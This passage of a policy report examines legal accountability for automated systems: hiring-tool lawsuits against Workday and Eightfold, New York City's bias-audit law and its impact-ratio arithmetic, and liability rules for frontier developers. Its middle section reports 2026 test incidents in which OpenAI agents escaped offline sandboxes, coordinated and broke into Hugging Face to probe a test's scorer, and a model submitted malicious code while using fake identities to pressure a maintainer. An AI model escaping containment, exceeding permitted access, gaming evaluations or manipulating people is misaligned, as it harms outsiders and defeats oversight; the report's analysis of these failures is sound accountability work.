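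Some of these powers are weak evidence of agency. Any customer can end a contract with a caterer, but that does not make the caterer the customer's agent. The power to reconfigure and overrule the tool is stronger evidence. Workday's main defence, that customers control the features, even helps Chang here because it makes control easier to show. But the same facts make it harder to show that employers handed over the decision, which the plaintiffs must also prove.

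Workday says it only supplies a tool. Chang would test this by how much weight the software's output carries. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before a human looks at them, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates without scoring them. If the software makes recommendations, the answer depends on how recruiters use them. A recommendation is in effect a decision if recruiters almost never disagree with the software. Interview records could show this, for instance if nobody below a certain score ever got an interview.

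Chang treats Workday as a clear case of automatic rejection, but that remains an allegation. If Workday is right that a recruiter is always involved, its products belong in the middle category, where the answer could differ by employer. That would support Workday's argument against trying all the claims together.

A test based on what recruiters do would at least be hard to evade. In the Michigan case, a vendor could reduce its legal exposure by working less closely with the agency. A hiring vendor might try to reduce its own by calling its rejections advice and giving a recruiter a button to approve them, but under Chang's test this would make no difference if the recruiter approved them all.

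Chang points out that staffing agencies have faced such liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. Both points weigh against an objection vendors may raise, that liability would cripple the software industry. The contracts will determine how strong an incentive vendors have to prevent errors, since a vendor with enough bargaining power could make its customers pay for them.

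California's employment regulations already contain a similar rule. Since October 2025 they have defined an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. The judge, the regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers all reached the same conclusion, but less independently than Chang claims, because the regulators finalised their wording after Lin's ruling and the lawyers were arguing their case before her. The regulation matters more for its legal force than as corroboration, especially now that Lin has let applicants from other states sue Workday under Californian law.

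### Why the federal retreat did not end the case

In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley's agency theory. In January 2025, under a new administration, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In an April 2025 executive order, the president directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability.

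A president cannot repeal a statute by telling agencies which cases to pursue. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and people can sue under it themselves. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. That also changes little for the theory that Workday acted as employers' agent, because Judge Lin had relied on the word "agent" and earlier cases, not on the EEOC's view.

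The age claim is less secure. The age discrimination law has no equally explicit provision for applicants, and two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that applicants cannot claim disparate impact under it. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately. Workday can still appeal it after a final judgment. The only claim that thousands of people have joined could therefore fail on this legal question even if they prove that the software disadvantaged them.

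The retreat also has a practical drawback. A federal agency can investigate without first finding a wronged applicant, but private plaintiffs need lawyers willing to work for years without knowing whether they will be paid.

### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a score

In January 2026, another group of applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, in a California state court. Unlike Mobley, they brought their claims in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute. Chang thinks they avoided the agency theory because Eightfold only makes recommendations and so has less influence on the hiring decision.

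The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that assemble information about people into reports for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can dispute mistakes, which the reporting company must then investigate. The plaintiffs must persuade the court that Eightfold's assessments count as reports under the Act, but they do not have to prove that the software is biased.

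If they succeed, applicants would gain a form of recourse that a victory for Mobley might not provide. Someone whose résumé the software had misread could correct the error while the vacancy was still open, and the employer would learn of it in time to reconsider. Applicants could also use copies of their assessments to prove that AI had scored them, proof that Workday says most members of the age collective lack.

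The right to dispute works best for factual errors, such as a missing qualification or another person's criminal record. An applicant who receives a low grade based on correct details would have much less to dispute. Eric Loomis had this problem with his COMPAS score, because he could check the answers behind it but not their weights. A tool that uses accurate graduation dates to mark down older applicants would be hard to challenge through disputes, and exposing it would still require comparing many applicants' results.

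## New York City's Local Law 144: bias audits that few employers published

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have a recent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes differ between groups. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require such audits of commercial software, and reports that a search in late 2023 found audits for only 18 of 391 employers.

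### Which tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its detailed rules, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), apply to software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates. The employer must also rely on the output in at least one of these ways:

- It considers nothing else.
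- It gives the output more weight than any other single factor.
- It lets the output overrule a conclusion that people had already reached.

An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally, even though the software makes the same mistakes either way.

The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that scans a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. A feature like Workday's Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings, would probably be exempt.

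*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, attributes the narrow definition to industry lobbying. By the time the city finished its rules, most companies considered their tools exempt.

### The employer's duty and the auditor's fee

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of its data and the results for each group. Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and the qualifications it assesses. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, even if it mentions no particular job. Breaking these rules can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law is unclear on whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

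All these duties fall on the employer. According to DCWP's guidance, the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". The city placed the duties on employers because it can regulate those within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. However, most employers lease their tools and cannot see the training data or change the model. Local Law 144 does not require the builder to do either, although it can do both.

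A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, and several employers can then share that audit. Whoever commissions the audit chooses and pays the auditor. The city does not approve auditors, but it disqualifies anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since otherwise nobody could be hired as an auditor. But an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client, who can hire somebody else. *Auditing Work* reports that interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

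### How to calculate an impact ratio

The law's central measure is the impact ratio. Suppose 400 people from one group apply and the tool selects 100 of them, a selection rate of 25%. From another group, 200 people apply and it selects 30, a rate of 15%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the impact ratio for the smaller group is

15% ÷ 25% = 0.60

A ratio of 1 means the tool selected both groups at the same rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

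Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have had to select 40 people from the smaller group to meet it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can publish it and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

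The ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 despite being useless. The law also doesn't require audits to check for age or disability bias, so a perfect audit would not have addressed two of Derek Mobley's main claims against Workday.

For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median can conceal a large disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

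Pooling can hide a disparity too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. This invented example shows what can happen when one tool screens for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
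| Job 2 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 300 (40%) | 130 of 300 (43%) | 1.00 |

The tool disadvantages group B in both jobs, but it appears to favour them slightly in the combined figures because more of group B applied for the job that was easier to get.

An applicant who found an impact ratio of 0.60 on an employer's website could do little about it. The employer's notice must explain how to request a different selection process "if available", but DCWP's rules do not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", which overstates it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) explains that applicants can write to the employer to ask what type of data the tool collects and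 where it comes from, and should get an answer within 30 days. The law does not entitle them to their own score.

### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers and checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. At the time, 267 of the employers had openings in New York City, and the study found 14 audits and 12 notices to applicants among them. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. The sample came from companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

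*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the largest study of the audits themselves. It was presented in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on hiring discrimination. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though the law does not cover all such software.

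At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386. These findings are closer than they look, because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so if nine in 386 were low and they were scattered at random, roughly four audits in ten would include at least one.

Many of the reported ratios are also unreliable because applicants often do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some of this information was missing. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their group. If all 50 belonged to the smaller group and the tool had rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 30 out of 250, and its impact ratio 0.48. If the tool had selected all 50, the rate would be 80 out of 250, and the ratio 1.28. Gerchick and colleagues applied this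 method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants who left out this information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28%.

Some audits included no real applicants. Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor created the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores would be fair to every group, but they don't show how the tool treats people.

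Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, published audits by the firm DCI Consulting Group of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the results appeared to come from the same underlying analysis. The law permits employers to share an audit if each of them contributes its own data or is using the tool for the first time, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

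### Why silence is hard to interpret

An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no hiring software or have decided that its software is exempt. It could also have sent its notices by email and posted its audit on a page that nobody can find. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

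The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law, an effect that a search for published audits would miss.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A year-long violation carries a maximum penalty of $547,500 (365 × $1,500), so an employer that sees a 1% chance of getting caught faces an expected cost of about $5,500. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.60 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits are therefore probably more favorable than the unpublished ones, though nobody can measure the difference.

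The law effectively penalises employers that measure bias and report it honestly. A duty to publish should prevent bias tests from being kept secret, as Workday's were, but it can't if employers decide whether the duty applies to them.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep all the audits in one public place. The city could also require every large employer to file a statement each year, including those that use no covered tool. An employer that filed nothing would then be violating the law, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a convenient interpretation of the rules.

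### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few, partly because people had trouble complaining. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. They work for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

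Even with better call handling, applicants would have had trouble reporting employers that gave no notice. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists failure to give notice as one of three violations the public can report, but DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. An applicant who never received a notice has no way to know either.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though some companies may have had more than one. The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies had published the results.

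All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that the city's checks missed likely problems among employers that had at least tried to comply. It does not show how many employers without a published audit were breaking the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first argument is weak because the department had mostly not looked for such evidence. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year and consult the city's technology office. But it declined the changes most likely to reach employers that publish nothing, which were to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations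 without a complaint, and investigate all 17 possible violations.

That reply came before a change of leadership. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained funding, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department is now better able to look for violations itself, and lack of resources is a less convincing reason not to. Removing the exemption for employers that give a tool slightly less weight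 would still require new rules.

### Rights and documents in later laws

Later American rules on hiring tools rely less on published audits:

| | What the employer must produce | What the law gives an applicant | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly audit, notice | Information about the data, on request | July 2023 |
| California employment regulations | Records, kept for four years | A discrimination claim | October 2025 |
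| Illinois | Notice | A discrimination claim | January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Risk assessment, notice | An explanation and, in some cases, an opt-out or human appeal | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice, records | An explanation, correction of errors, human review | January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Detailed notice | Notice only | October 2027 |

California's employment regulations give applicants the strongest remedy, because people can already sue under the state's discrimination law, and the regulations make clear that it covers automated tools. They cover discrimination by age and disability as well as by race and sex. They do not require an audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. An employer that avoids testing therefore weakens its defence, whereas in New York City it mainly avoids creating evidence against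 itself. However, the California regulations do not require employers to tell anyone about the tool, so an applicant may never suspect there are grounds to sue.

Illinois combines a similar ban with a duty to give notice. Its law prohibits AI that has the effect of discriminating, and specifically prohibits using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. However, the legislature left the content and timing of the notice to a state agency, which had postponed its rules as of June 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

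California's privacy regulations let a person ask how an employer used the technology to reach a decision about them, and sometimes let them refuse automated processing. But the regulations apply only if the tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer can avoid them by having a recruiter review the output and make the decision, as long as the recruiter understands the output. This is a better exemption than New York City's if the recruiter really reviews the output, because the applicant then gets a human decision. If the recruiter approves every recommendation, the employer should not qualify, but an applicant would find it hard to prove that this happened.

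Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to write regular assessments of a system's risks and the safeguards against them. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law drops the impact assessments but lets a person who receives an adverse decision get an explanation, correct wrong information and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant whose employer ignores a request can report it but cannot sue under this law.

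Connecticut's law gives applicants the least. Employers will have to name the tool, its purpose and the sources of its data. According to Cunningham and Witt, earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to tell people about a right to opt out and to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, but the final version requires neither. Applicants can still bring an ordinary discrimination claim, and an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the tool.

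Individual rights cannot fully replace audits. An explanation may help an applicant notice that software misread a qualification, but the applicant cannot tell from one result that the tool selects 25% of one group and 15% of another. That requires figures for whole groups, which applicants are more likely to get if the law requires the builder to supply the data and a regulator to choose the auditor.

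## Two frontier AI tests in 2026 that reached outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The same month, a model that a British government institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Both tests involved frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The outsiders they reached had not applied for a benefit or a job, were not being scored by a system, and did not know that a test was under way.

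### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It gave the tasks to agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI left off several safeguards that protect its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release accounted for most of what followed. Some agents used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

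OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used other people's accounts on four more services.

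The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI first thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

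The design of the test contributed to this. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Who could have stopped the test

OpenAI chose the risk and was the only party that could have refused it. It had several opportunities, as its own reports show:

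| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and finds forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents knock out an internal OpenAI service, and staff find signs that they had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
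| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility publicly |

The managers who dealt with the outage in early July did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen it in May. As with Robodebt, people inside the organisation had the relevant knowledge, but it did not reach those making the decision.

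Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

METR's investigation explains the agents' behaviour much better than it explains OpenAI's. Three researchers spent six days at the company, which set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their scope did not include how OpenAI had detected and investigated the incident, so no independent party has publicly explained why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

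METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. METR depends on AI companies for access, much as New York's bias auditors depend on their clients for fees. Its openness about the terms makes the findings easier to trust, but a company that can withhold access still has considerable influence over what outsiders learn.

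### What OpenAI has paid

OpenAI shut down the research model, stopped ExploitGym and rebuilt the affected systems. According to Fortune (2026), the company also paused training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant but has given no figure.

These measures help protect outsiders from future incidents but don't compensate anyone for this one. In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's users build defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of the company's losses. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to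 Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight OpenAI in court.

OpenAI's account of its response in August mentions no compensation. OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for cybersecurity work, which is useful but also makes Hugging Face more dependent on the company that harmed it. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026) reported in September that the chip company Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. That may have improved Hugging Face's bargaining position, but the customers whose accounts the agents used have no such backer.

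### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

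The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own reports partly support this. The company had seen agents get online in May and take over an internal service by early July, so it could have predicted that they might get out again. It could hardly have predicted their exact route, because the agents used previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't explain why Hugging Face should bear the cost of this one.

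The penalties might be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. Reaching the $100 million that Delangue asked for would take 20,000 violations by each entity, so the court would have to count something more numerous than incidents, such as customers who were misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but those would be hard to calculate for a research model that OpenAI never sold.

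None of this is designed to compensate Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution returns money or property that a company obtained improperly, which would not obviously cover a victim's repair bill. A court order on how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more, because it would protect outsiders who have not yet been harmed. A separate lawsuit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says that case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

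### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

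In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute allowed internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse, so it chose this risk. Anthropic could also have refused, or set conditions, because the institute was using a version of Mythos 5 that was not on sale. The maintainer could reject the code but had no way to refuse the test.

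The institute found the problem itself on 28 July and had published an account by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported it. It acted much faster than most of the public bodies in the earlier cases, but it had apparently run the test only days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked an outsider.

The only clear burden on the institute is the work of investigating. The maintainer may have wasted time on people who did not exist, but that loss would be too small to justify a lawsuit.

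Anthropic said it planned to examine the records of the British test. It had already reviewed four other incidents, in which the testers had told Claude it was offline, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model in that position might mistake a real target for part of a simulation, and the testers had not meant to expose anyone. The British institute, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose.

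If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had harmed users, Anthropic could have blamed the institute's settings, and the institute could have blamed Anthropic's model.

The institute sells no models, so commercial pressure cannot explain its choice. But like a company, it could run a cheaper or more realistic test while a stranger bore part of the risk.

### When the builder is also a victim

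OpenAI was partly subject to its own system. The agents caused the outage on 4 July and gained full control of one of its research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI had strong reason to prevent this, but its own exposure did not protect Hugging Face.

The first damage to OpenAI was mild, so staff took the service offline, closed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests two days later. The alert that led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym concerned its own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Its own exposure helped OpenAI discover the problem, but too late to protect Hugging Face.

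Exposure can also encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose a company expects a test to do $2 million of damage to its own computers and $8 million to outsiders, so it bears 20% of the harm. Backups costing $500,000 would save it $1.5 million, so it buys them, though they protect no one else. Watching the agents around the clock would cost $1 million and prevent another $400,000 of its own losses and $6 million of other people's. Society would gain $5.4 million from this monitoring, but the company would lose $600,000 because it bears only about 6% of the harm that monitoring would prevent.

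Cost may not have been the main obstacle at OpenAI, which already used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its other work but had not applied it to these tests. Delangue told Fortune that watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved them using lessons from the incident, so the earlier version might have done worse.

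The company and its staff also faced different risks. The on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June risked only minor consequences at work, whereas a pilot who ignores a warning light may die in the crash. The next month's damage fell on the company and on people outside it.

### Does realistic testing protect the public?

The case for such tests is strong. A developer needs to know what its model can do to choose the right safeguards before release, and testing with the usual restrictions on could understate the model's abilities. OpenAI expects other models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, defenders are better off learning about those abilities from a test than from a criminal attack. OpenAI also reported the software flaws its agents had found to the supplier, which could then fix them for its other customers.

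Measuring what a model can do rarely requires putting outsiders at risk. OpenAI intended ExploitGym to run offline. It later found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with ChatGPT's standard instructions and setup. A test can defensibly omit those, because they might hide what the model can do. Omitting the monitoring is much harder to defend, because software that only watches for trouble and alerts a person does not lower the model's score before the alert.

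Realism matters more when testing what a model would choose to do, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. A live target would give better evidence, but so might a convincing copy of the internet or a company that had agreed to be attacked for payment. Both alternatives cost the tester more than using an outsider without asking.

Even if a test benefits the public overall and the tester acts reasonably, the tester can still owe compensation when it goes wrong, as in Fletcher's case of the ship and the dock. Hugging Face posed no comparable risk to OpenAI. Hugging Face's servers had flaws that another attacker might have found, which could justify reducing its compensation but not refusing it. If the public benefits from a government institute's tests, taxpayers can compensate the people those tests harm. A private developer should pay for damage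 from its own tests, as some bills now before American legislators would require.

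## Rules that would make frontier developers answer for harm

OpenAI could have given Hugging Face the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face asked for and stayed in business. But no developer could pay for the worst harm feared from frontier models, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. Liability gives a developer a reason to take care only up to the value of what it can lose, so lawmakers are also considering inspections and powers to block dangerous models.

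### Sharing the danger but not the gain

People who build frontier models are more exposed to their own systems than people who sell fraud detectors. They use the models every day, and a catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. The risk of dying in a crash gives a pilot enough reason to be careful, but AI developers gain far more than other people from taking the risk.

Suppose releasing a model brings a 1% chance of killing everybody. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would put the cost of this risk at $130,000 per person. (That value comes from much smaller risks, so it is probably too low here.) A founder whose shares would gain $1 billion would still have a large net gain. Someone who gets $1,000 worth of better software faces the same danger, with no say in it, and would have a net loss of $129,000.

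Competition weakens the incentive further. A developer that expects a rival to build the same model anyway would lose profits by holding back, without making its own staff much safer. The developer with the lowest estimate of the danger is also likely to build it first, and its estimate may be wrong.

As with scoring tools, the builder of a frontier model knows more than outsiders about what its system can do, and many people contribute to any harm. But ProPublica could measure COMPAS's errors because the software had already scored thousands of people, whereas nobody can count catastrophes in advance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also points out that a high-risk application does damage through a particular use, while a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of its abilities, whatever its intended use. A careful buyer can therefore do less to make it safe.

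### Ordinary and strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, and American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Its best argument is that the company holds the facts about a model's design, training and safety choices, so a victim may be unable to prove carelessness even when the company was very careless. Loomis similarly could not examine the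 weights behind his COMPAS score.

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing law would work better. But legal experts told her that it may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what an agent does, and few precedents settle how a developer and a user should share the cost. American anti-hacking law, for example, generally requires an intentional break-in, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

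Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill such gaps. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third bill, the AI LEAD Act, covers defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

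### When the harm is larger than the company

All of these proposals assume that the developer can pay. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell analysed injurers that are judgment-proof, meaning that they own less than they would owe. Such injurers have too little reason to take care, buy insurance or avoid dangerous activities.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so even under strict liability it expects to pay at most $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion), which is 10% of the expected harm. If it could put the model in a subsidiary that owned only $1 billion, and courts respected the separation, that share would drop to 0.2%.

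For such a company, strict liability can produce less care than a negligence rule. Suppose a $0.4 billion safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, saving society $2.5 billion in expected harm.

- Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers the developer's expected payment from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. Saving $0.25 billion is not worth $0.4 billion, so the developer does without it.
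- Under negligence, a developer that adopts the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway. It saves the whole $0.5 billion, so it adopts the safeguard.

This advantage disappears if courts can't tell whether the developer took care, and secrecy makes that likely. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, neither rule would give the developer enough reason to adopt it, even though society would gain from it.

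### Insurance, punitive damages and licences

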